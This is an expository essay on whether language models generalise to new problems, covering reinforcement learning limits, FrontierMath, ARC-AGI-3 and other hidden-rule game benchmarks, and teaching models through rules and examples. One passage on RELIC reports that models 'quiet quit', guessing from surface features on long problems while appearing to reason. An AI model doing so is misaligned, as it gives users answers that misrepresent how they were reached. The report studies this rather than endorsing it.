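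A single training run may bring both losses and gains. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a model at first mostly repeats choices that have already earned rewards and rarely tries a potentially better one, so any expansion in what it can solve would have to come later. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw the opposite order on two mathematics tests, where the model could solve more questions partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end.

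### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

Pass@k measures how much the range of problems a model can solve has grown, but not which kinds of problems it has gained. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of generalisation in mathematics and tests each with program-generated problems.

Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to a more complex case. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles in an eight-sided figure might be tested on a twelve-sided one.

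Compositional generalisation means combining methods that the model learned separately. For example, it might practise finding the largest common factor of two whole numbers, and separately practise factorising polynomials. In the test, it must find that the largest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 is x² + 1.

Transformative generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a different one. In one practice problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts by working through the cases. In the test problem, it must count the words of length n it can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Working through the cases is now impractical. The easier method is to start with the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

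Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems for each test. Exploratory generalisation, the ability to solve harder versions of the practised problems, improved most. On "who lives in which house" logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points at the practised levels of difficulty and by 53 points at a harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 points and 8 points. The gains also levelled off. On common factors, training on the four easiest levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

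Gains on compositional problems were small. The model usually mastered both skills separately but still failed when a problem required them together. Its accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most cases. In the case about matrix rank, the model had done unusually well on the unconventional problems before training, and training lowered its accuracy.

The gains shrink as the problems become less like those in training, which is what the coverage reading predicts. But the training was narrow, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with strings of letters, and a company that trains on thousands of kinds of problems might get a different result.

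Sun and colleagues also tested leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and their accuracy fell to almost zero at the hardest levels. In about 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, DeepSeek-R1 had found the right answer and then rejected it, so not all of the errors came from an inability to solve the problem.

### When a reward for the answer teaches a procedure

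In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how rewarding only the final answer can teach a model a step-by-step method. In their task, the model receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one chain, and it must name the last point of that chain. Given the links 4→7, 2→9, 7→1 and 9→5 and the starting point 4, it should write 7 and then 1.

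Like the cup problem, this is probably too much for a single forward pass once the chains are long enough, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing down each point in turn.

Before training, the model in the proof moves forward along a chain somewhat more often than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. It stops at the end of either chain and earns a reward if it is the right one. Let h be the probability that it makes at least one long jump on the way, and let S be its chance of success if it makes none. After a long jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so:

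probability of a reward = (1 − h) · S + h/2

When the starting point is near the end, h is small and the reward depends mostly on whether the model moved forward. When it is far away, h is close to 1 and the model earns a reward about half the time whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing from the reward about which steps were good. If each step has a 10% chance of being a long jump, a two-step walk has no long jumps 81% of the time, but a 50-step walk has none only 0.5% of the time.

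Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that what the model learns depends on whether its training includes simple problems. Suppose a fixed share c of the training problems start within a few steps of the end of a chain with n points. The model then learns to move forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, from any starting point, including those farther from the end than any it practised on. The training time this takes grows at most in proportion to n²/(c·ε²). But if every training problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, the model stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

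The proof covers a transformer with one simplified layer and an idealised form of training, so the researchers also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its problems were sets of equations that define variables in terms of one another, with difficulty measured by how much reasoning they require. All the scores are for problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
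|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model that practised only up to difficulty 10 did far better at difficulty 15 than the model that practised only at difficulty 15. This is strong evidence for transfer to longer problems of the same kind. However, training on only very simple problems also failed. OMEGA's models practised on easy cases too, and in some subjects they still made little progress at higher levels.

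These results help explain the dispute about base models. The theorem assumes that the model already has a slight tendency to step in the right direction, and training only strengthens it, so in that sense the model learns nothing new. But suppose a procedure takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the procedure about once in 10²² tries, too rarely for anyone to observe. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.9%, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A model can therefore learn to solve problems it could not solve in practice by becoming more reliable at steps it could already take. Reinforcement learning can do this only if the training includes problems short enough for those steps to earn a recognisable reward.

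### Open problems in mathematics

Tests on small models can't show how much the strongest systems have improved, but research mathematics might, because its problems are hard and some have no published solution that a model could have memorized.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what transformers can do. But the problems have known answers that a program can check, so they are similar in form to the ones developers use for reinforcement learning. The rise could come from better general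 methods or from much more practice on advanced mathematics.

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, goes further because its 68 problems were unsolved when the test began. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in a fixed-budget run in September 2026.

The two successes and 66 failures are weak evidence about how well models reason on unfamiliar problems. A problem may be open because it needs a new idea, because few people have tried it, or because its specialists don't know the method from another field that would solve it. A model trained on most of the literature has an advantage with neglected problems, and could solve them without a new idea. The failures don't show that models reason worse than people, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

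The two readings predict different things about the solutions. If coverage explains the gains, the problems that models solve should be solvable with known methods, perhaps ones from separate papers, and the rest should stay unsolved even with much larger budgets. If the models have methods that transfer, some solutions should contain steps that specialists can't trace to earlier work. Success should then depend more on how long and difficult a solution is than on how closely it resembles published ones. Specialists could test this by sorting open problems, before any model tries them, by whether they expect known methods to be enough.

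Solving an open problem with known methods would still be a considerable achievement. In OMEGA's terms, it would be exploratory or compositional generalisation, like most mathematicians' research.

### Krishnan's later view

Krishnan's *Epicycles All The Way Down* offers a more careful version of the coverage reading. The title refers to ancient astronomers, who explained the paths of the planets by adding circles to circles. This improved their predictions, but they never found the simple law of gravity that produces the paths. Krishnan calls such a law a "generator" and argues that language models usually learn approximations, like the circles, instead of the generator.

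He supports this with a theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Roughly, a learner that sees only correct examples can't always be sure of finding the program that produced them, because too many programs fit. Krishnan thinks that reasoning loosens this limit, since a model that tries things out can also learn from its wrong attempts. He describes reasoning as a search through the many procedures a model has learned. But he thinks the same difficulty then applies to the ways of reasoning, because they are learned patterns too.

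Ran-Milo and colleagues provide a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim. They examined 100 correct solutions by the trained model to a simplified version of their equation problems. In 98, the model traced the chain of variables back from the question and then calculated forward along it. Although another language model classified the solutions and the sample excluded wrong answers, rewarding the model for final answers had evidently produced the general rule. Krishnan allows for such cases and says only that the process isn't robust, which OMEGA's uneven results support.

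He also concedes that what models do outside their training data is, for most purposes, reasoning, even if they build it out of patterns. On problems that models already solve, his view therefore differs little in practice from the transfer reading. He differs in expecting future machines that can do any job people do now but are "not adaptable enough to do any job that humans think up". He doesn't explain how to identify in advance the jobs these machines couldn't do, so his prediction can be criticized as unfalsifiable, like other claims about problems outside the training distribution.

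## Learning unfamiliar games by playing them

Krishnan predicts that future machines won't be able to adapt to every job people invent. This is hard to test with jobs, but researchers can test something similar with games. A player given no instructions has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a game novel only if its rules, goals or objects' properties are unknown at first or change during play, so a new level of a familiar game doesn't count.

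These games are the most direct test of the critics' fourth premise, that language models fail on new problems or need far more training than people do. Researchers can count the moves a player makes before winning, which shows how much experience the player needed.

### From puzzles to games

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of puzzles, until the first reasoning models arrived. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Leading models now do well on both, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes this is partly because they trained on many similar puzzles.

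In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. Random moves occasionally win a first level but almost never a later one.

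The designers tried to remove anything a player could already know. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and they are meant to be unlike existing games. The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

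### What counts as human performance

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each participant received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that every game had at least two solvers.

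A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model takes, then:

level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The test stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. A model can score slightly over 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

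Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for the game. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on that level, it scores 1.7%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from September 2026, describes the baseline as the median action count among players who completed the level. The paper calls it the "upper-median best human" action count, which sounds like an above-average player but means almost the same thing. The paper ranks those players from fewest actions to most and gives the example of choosing third place out of four or five. Third out of five is the ordinary median, and third out of four is the higher of the two middle counts.

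Both definitions leave out everyone who got stuck. If only four of the ten people finish a level, the baseline comes from those four, so an average participant should score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the scoring rules make a figure well below 100% plausible.

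### Six months of scores

These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, all from ARC Prize's own minimal test software:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
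| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The models' scores below 1% mean that they rarely got past the first level. A much simpler system scored 12.58% in a trial competition in August 2025, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the trial used only three hidden games. The system was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen. It explored widely so that it might reach a winning position by chance.

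ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recordings of the two models to explain why they did so badly. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two actions to make the picture.

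The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding a board with colour. Across the recordings, the models wasted moves testing rules from other games, such as Tetris and Breakout.

A model could win a level without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

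This analysis supports the critics, especially where models forced a new game into a familiar pattern, but it has some weaknesses as evidence. AI coding agents first analyzed the recordings, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 hadn't returned its reasoning in the normal test, so its explanations came from a separate run designed to elicit them. The test software also limited what the models could remember.

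### The dispute over memory

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. For its official scores, the foundation chose a minimal harness that provided no tools and carried each of the model's replies forward to the next turn. The foundation argued that a future AGI won't need help designed for a particular task, and that a score achieved with a custom harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

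To support this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games too. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The experiment only partially supports this, because neither game was among the three that the researchers had used.

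In July, OpenAI complained about how the official harness handled memory, not about special strategies. Its models write private reasoning before each move, but the harness discarded it afterward. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both settings for the 25 public games, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens. The new settings contained no information about the games, and OpenAI also uses them in its own products.

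This gives another possible explanation for some of the failures ARC Prize found. A model may fail to turn its observations into a plan because it can't reason well about a new game, or because it loses its earlier reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement shows that memory was a large part of the problem for that model, but we can't infer from it how much GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 would have gained from keeping their earlier reasoning.

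ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games at four of the six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
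|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the developer's memory features than at its highest setting without them. Memory evidently mattered more than how much Astra reasoned before each move.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. TNW also points out that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells the model.

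The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but it partly measures skill at taking notes. The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because a human player doesn't forget their reasoning after each move. The higher score is more relevant to whether a transformer-based system can learn these games.

### What Astra's scores show

ARC Prize had expected that even models able to solve the games would need more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

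Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for two moving parts. The models of spring 2026 had often failed to turn their observations into plans like this.

For short puzzle games, these results are strong evidence against the fourth premise. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, which also accounts for what a player already knew. The score counts only actions within the game, leaving out both Astra's pretraining and a person's years of experience.

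It also doesn't account for cost. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 for the semi-private games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. Three games had been public since July 2025, and the foundation warned in its paper that developers could generate many lookalikes for training. ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and describes its games as tightly limited, with fixed rules and definite goals.

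### Seventy games made of text

One way to check for overfitting is to give the models a different kind of hidden-rule game. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 handmade games. A sample of 21 was published in August 2026, and the rest are private. Each game appears as a short string of text, often on a single line, so the player doesn't need to understand a picture. The player acts by choosing single characters, usually from fewer than ten options.

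In one game, the player carries the letter n and uses it to build a bridge across a barrier. The third level has a barrier three times as wide, which the bridge can't cross. Many games offer a "creative mode" for safe experiments, where the player can discover that standing on the symbol ~ triples the bridge's length. The player then has to return to the level, carry the ~ to the barrier and build the bridge from it. Other games have stranger rules, such as one in which lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

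The researchers sorted the games into seven tiers of ten by how hard machines found them. They gave models a basic harness that kept each model's reasoning from turn to turn where possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model. The weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. In 57 of the games, at least one model with the basic harness could usually win, but this was true of only 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest tiers.

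At least one person won each game on their first attempt. The researchers counted a single human winner as enough, so the results don't show that people scored 70 and Opus 5 scored 50. They recruited players through personal contacts, academics and puzzle communities, and many of them enjoyed puzzles. Some used pen and paper, and some games took over an hour. The study gives no win rate for a typical person.

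Most models also played each game only once, so another run could give a somewhat different total. A run that reached its cost or time limit counted as a loss, although this happened to Opus 5 only once.

The researchers also tested whether models failed because they couldn't discover the rules or because they couldn't use them. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. Gemini won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. In the one game it didn't win with the rules, they still helped it reach seven of the eight levels instead of two.

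This is especially clear evidence that Gemini had trouble working out the games' rules, which it usually failed to do. When it was given the rules, it could plan and keep track of the games well enough to win nearly all of them. It also almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect if it had needed that mode to learn the rules.

On levels that both Gemini and people won, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini therefore didn't need noticeably more practice on the levels it could solve. This comparison leaves out the levels where Gemini failed, and people may have learned more efficiently than Gemini on those.

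Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro won every level, although it had scored only 0.40% on the official semi-private games. Gemini took a median of 24 steps per level, and people took 23.

The researchers took this as a sign that part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from its visual format. But the new versions differed in other ways too. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, translating them removed some of their spatial logic, and the new harness preserved Gemini's reasoning. So the experiment shows that Gemini could discover rules of roughly this kind, but not how much of its earlier failure came from seeing the games as grids.

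Battleday and colleagues conclude that the latest models can discover unknown rules in many kinds of new game. They suggest this may be because developers now train models in a vast range of interactive environments, so many short games fall between ones the models have already practised. This explanation fits the coverage reading of reinforcement learning and would explain how a game can be new and still lie within the range of a model's experience, but it is speculation because the researchers couldn't inspect the training.

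### Writing down the rules as a program

Some researchers have tried to help models discover rules by making them state their guesses exactly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The process works like this:

1. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program.
2. The harness runs the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions.
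3. The model uses the program to search for a plan, either to win or to test an uncertain rule.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops when something unexpected happens.

The harness supplies this method but not the rules of any game. Schema's results appeared on 30 September 2026. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games with and without Schema:

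| Reasoning setting | Won with the basic harness | Won with Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Even without Schema, Astra won 19 games at its maximum setting, including four of the six from the two hardest tiers. The sample is small but probably fair, because Gemini had done about equally well on the public and private games. Astra is also unlikely to have trained on the games, which had been public for only a few weeks when it came out.

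On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's usual coding software and 99.2% with Schema. These scores are weaker evidence of how the model handles new games, because anyone designing a harness can study the public ones. ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard for this reason.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. When the model described the rules in ordinary prose instead of a program, the score fell to 58.8%. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped a plan after a wrong prediction.

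Earlier harnesses had helped less. In the DiG-bench study, where the researchers could compare the two, models did no better on the hardest tiers in coding agents than in the basic harness. One of these agents had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A harness's high score on one set of games is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help with another.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea without relying on a language model to write the program. In the study, people and machines played ten simple video games made of coloured squares. They had to learn through play which squares were dangerous, what happened when objects touched and how to win.

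Their system kept 20 possible sets of rules at a time. It ran each one as a simulation, compared the results with what had happened in the game, and favoured the sets that fitted best. It then changed one rule at a time to look for better sets. It chose its moves partly to make progress and partly to test where the 20 sets disagreed.

Within ten lives per game, this system solved all ten games, and the median person solved nine. An agent based on the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B completed at most one of the four levels in any game, and none in seven of the games. A standard reinforcement learning system learning from scratch completed no levels.

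This was good evidence in 2025 that people learned such games far better than that language model did. It's less clear what gave the successful system its advantage. The researchers had given it the language in which the games' rules were written, so it only had to find the right combination of known parts, though there were more than 10²⁰ possible combinations for a game with five kinds of object. People didn't have that language, but they had other knowledge they could use.

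Human results also varied widely. In one game that required experimenting with combinations of objects, about 25% of people were as efficient as the rule-learning system, but 40% couldn't complete even two levels. In another game, which required quick planning to protect allies, the median person completed none of the four levels, while the rule-learning system completed all four.

Schema uses the same general method, but the language model supplies more of the solution. The model decides how to describe the objects, writes the rules in an ordinary programming language and chooses what to test. Coding agents handled Brainfuck in a similar way, by writing Python generators. A person still designed Schema's cycle of predicting, checking and planning. Its results therefore don't show that a model would always adopt that method unprompted, though Astra's basic results suggest that a model often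 doesn't need to.

### Commercial video games

Small puzzle games are easier to test than the video games people buy. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow that gap in *AI GAMESTORE* by adapting 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. A language model wrote a short version of each game, and people tested it and asked for corrections.

The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. They also tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received a description of the game, recent screenshots and their own notes. The game paused after each second of play so the model could choose its next moves.

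The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. If a model matched the human median on half the games and scored the minimum of 1% on the rest, its overall score would be 10%. All seven models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. On most of the others, they usually scored between 10% and 30% of the human median.

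The models did about as badly on games that required little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games, so slow reactions don't explain much of this gap. They had particular trouble when a game required them to remember things, plan or work out how it behaved. They often took 20 minutes or more to play two minutes of a game.

These results support the fourth premise for the models tested, but they don't isolate the effect of new rules. The models had a description of each game, and the originals were popular enough that some people had probably played similar games. The test also combined several difficulties, including reading screenshots and choosing a full second of actions at a time. All seven models came before the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in summer 2026, so their results don't necessarily describe current models.

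Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, argues more broadly that AI systems can't yet learn unseen video games. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which he and his colleagues argue that programs famous for beating people were usually built or trained for a single game. Reinforcement learning can take millions or billions of practice games, and a trained system may fail when the colours or positions on the screen change. Planning programs are more flexible, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game.

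The paper criticizes language models for having trained mostly on text, with little experience of how actions change a game. It argues that when they do play well, they often rely on software that people designed for that game. Togelius was blunter in an interview about adapting a long-running game benchmark for language models. "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them," he said in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*.

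This is now too strong a claim about language models in general. GPT-6 Astra learned hidden-rule games using general memory features, and it won most of the public DiG-bench games in a basic harness. Togelius and his colleagues could reply that these aren't the games they have in mind. As a standard, they propose that an AI learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of picking an unfamiliar game from a store.

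The puzzle results leave much of that challenge untested. The ARC-AGI-3 games change only when the player acts, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. Most take only a few minutes to solve. A commercial game may require the player to understand a moving 3D scene, react to opponents, cope with chance and choose between many goals. The scores also don't show whether a model gets better at learning new games after playing several, because ARC Prize scores each game separately.

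MazeBench is a longer game, set in a 3D world of 256 connected rooms where players solve puzzles to collect 100 gems. In a 36-hour run with Schema, GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems. The top 50 people on the leaderboard collected a median of 29 and played for an average of about 37 hours. Astra solved one ice maze with a rule it had learned about 25,000 actions earlier. The result comes close to Togelius's standard for learning time, but it is from a single run in a world of puzzles, using a purpose-built harness.

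Evidence from commercial games is less systematic. OpenAI's July post describes GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a lot about the original. Google DeepMind (2026) claims "human-like play" for its SIMA 2 agent in 3D games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, but playing well-known games doesn't show that an agent can quickly learn an unfamiliar one.

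A useful next step would be to run Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the private AI GameStore games, with memory that lasts from move to move. If they still scored below 10% of the human median, that would show that their success with hidden rules does not extend to ordinary video games. If they came close to the median, running the same games without pauses could show how much the remaining gap depends on speed.

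## Teaching a model compared with teaching a child

In most of these games, players had to work out the rules for themselves. Someone who teaches a child Wordle makes the game much easier by explaining what the colours mean and perhaps playing a round or two. The critics' third premise is that people, even children, solve new problems after little instruction, and it assumes this kind of help.

A user can teach a model a new game by stating the rules in the prompt or adding a few finished games, and a developer can fine-tune it. Teaching a child mixes all three, because explanations, examples and practice all leave lasting changes in the brain. A model may be easy to teach in one of these ways and hard in another.

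### Explaining the rules

Victor Taelin's bounty of April 2024 is a rare case of people competing to explain a new problem to a model. The puzzle in Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* is a row of symbols, each of which is A#, #A, B# or #B. When the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the player removes the pair if the letters match and swaps them if the letters differ. The puzzle ends when no # signs face each other. For example:

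A# B# #A #A → A# #A B# #A → B# #A → #A B#

The first step swaps B# and #A, the second removes A# and #A, and the third swaps the two that remain.

Contestants could write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, with as many examples as they liked, but they could not fine-tune the model. The model then had up to 32,000 tokens to solve a random row of 12 symbols without running code. To win, a prompt had to work at least 45 times out of 50. Taelin was confident that the average child could learn the puzzle unaided, and that no GPT would ever solve a row of 20 symbols without code.

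According to XAGI Labs' *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models initially solved about 10% of the puzzles, and contestants raised this to over 90% within 48 hours. Krishnan writes that someone claimed the $10k prize within a day. The models' weights stayed the same, so the early failures had much to do with how people explained the puzzle.

The winning prompt took far more effort than most parents put into explaining a game. Contestants tried many versions, and some worked only with the strongest models. One contestant found that Claude 3 Sonnet made too many mistakes whatever he changed. But Taelin didn't test any children, so his claim about them is a guess. His prediction about 20 symbols is mostly about length. If half the symbols face each way, a row of 12 takes at most 6 × 6 = 36 steps and a row of 20 takes at most 100, but each step is equally easy.

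Models of that period could also explain rules that they failed to follow. Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, described several simple games to GPT models, which played against an opponent that moved at random. The study did not include children. GPT-4o won 92% of its tic-tac-toe games at the best setting for randomness in its output, but only 50% at another. A perfect player would win 99.6%. In Battleship, GPT-4o lost every game because it made invalid moves, although all the models could describe the games and good strategies for them.

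Longer lists of rules are a harder test. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, gave models an invented grammar and asked whether it could produce a certain string of symbols. A tiny grammar might have these rules:

- A sentence is an X followed by a Y.
- An X is "t43" followed by "t51".
- A Y is "t66" followed by "t72".

This grammar allows "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The real grammars had up to several hundred rules, and the strings up to 50 symbols. A program generated both at random, so the models had almost certainly never seen them.

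In tests from April and May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, while guessing would score 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

The work required by standard methods grows with the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes about 1,000 times as much work as a string of 5. But as the strings got longer, the models' reasoning peaked at about a tenth of the length allowed and then got shorter.

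Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models mostly applied the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features such as the string's length. The researchers call this "quiet quitting". They couldn't read the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but these models also wrote less on harder problems, so the researchers inferred that they did the same.

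RELIC shows that models from early 2025 could understand an explanation and still fail to apply it when it was long and complicated. RELIC includes no human scores, but a child could not manage its 500 rules and 50 symbols. Ordinary games have far fewer rules, and an explanation can be enough for those. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 69 of the 70 games in DiG-bench once it was given the rules.

### Showing examples

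Children can often pick up a simple rule from one example. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave letter-string analogies like Lewis and Mitchell's to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and several language models.

The first puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, the next used Greek letters, and the last used this invented alphabet:

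\* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :

If "\* @" becomes "\* %", then "~ $" should become "~ {", because the last symbol moves one place along the list. These are the average scores:

| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

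Three of the four models beat the children with the ordinary alphabet, but all four lost to them with the symbols. The children did about equally well with all three sets of characters. This is good evidence for the critics because the study measured how models and actual children cope with the same change.

The models also had some advantages. They saw a worked example that the children didn't, and the prompt for each puzzle included their earlier answers. Claude 3.5 could identify the next or previous symbol in the list about as well as it could for ordinary letters. So at least for that model, difficulty finding neighboring symbols in an unfamiliar alphabet doesn't fully explain the trouble.

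But the models could reply with at most ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought, while the children could take their time and look back at the alphabet. Like the early Wordle results, this one describes models that had to answer immediately.

The University of Amsterdam's press release *An 8 year old defeats AI* (December 2025) goes further than the study. It contrasts the children's 67% with an AI average of 34%, which is the four models' average on the symbols alone, and leaves out their better scores with ordinary letters. It also calls them four of "today's leading AI models", although they were all more than a year old by then and reasoning models had become common. It would be easy to test whether a 2026 model with room to reason would still lose to the children.

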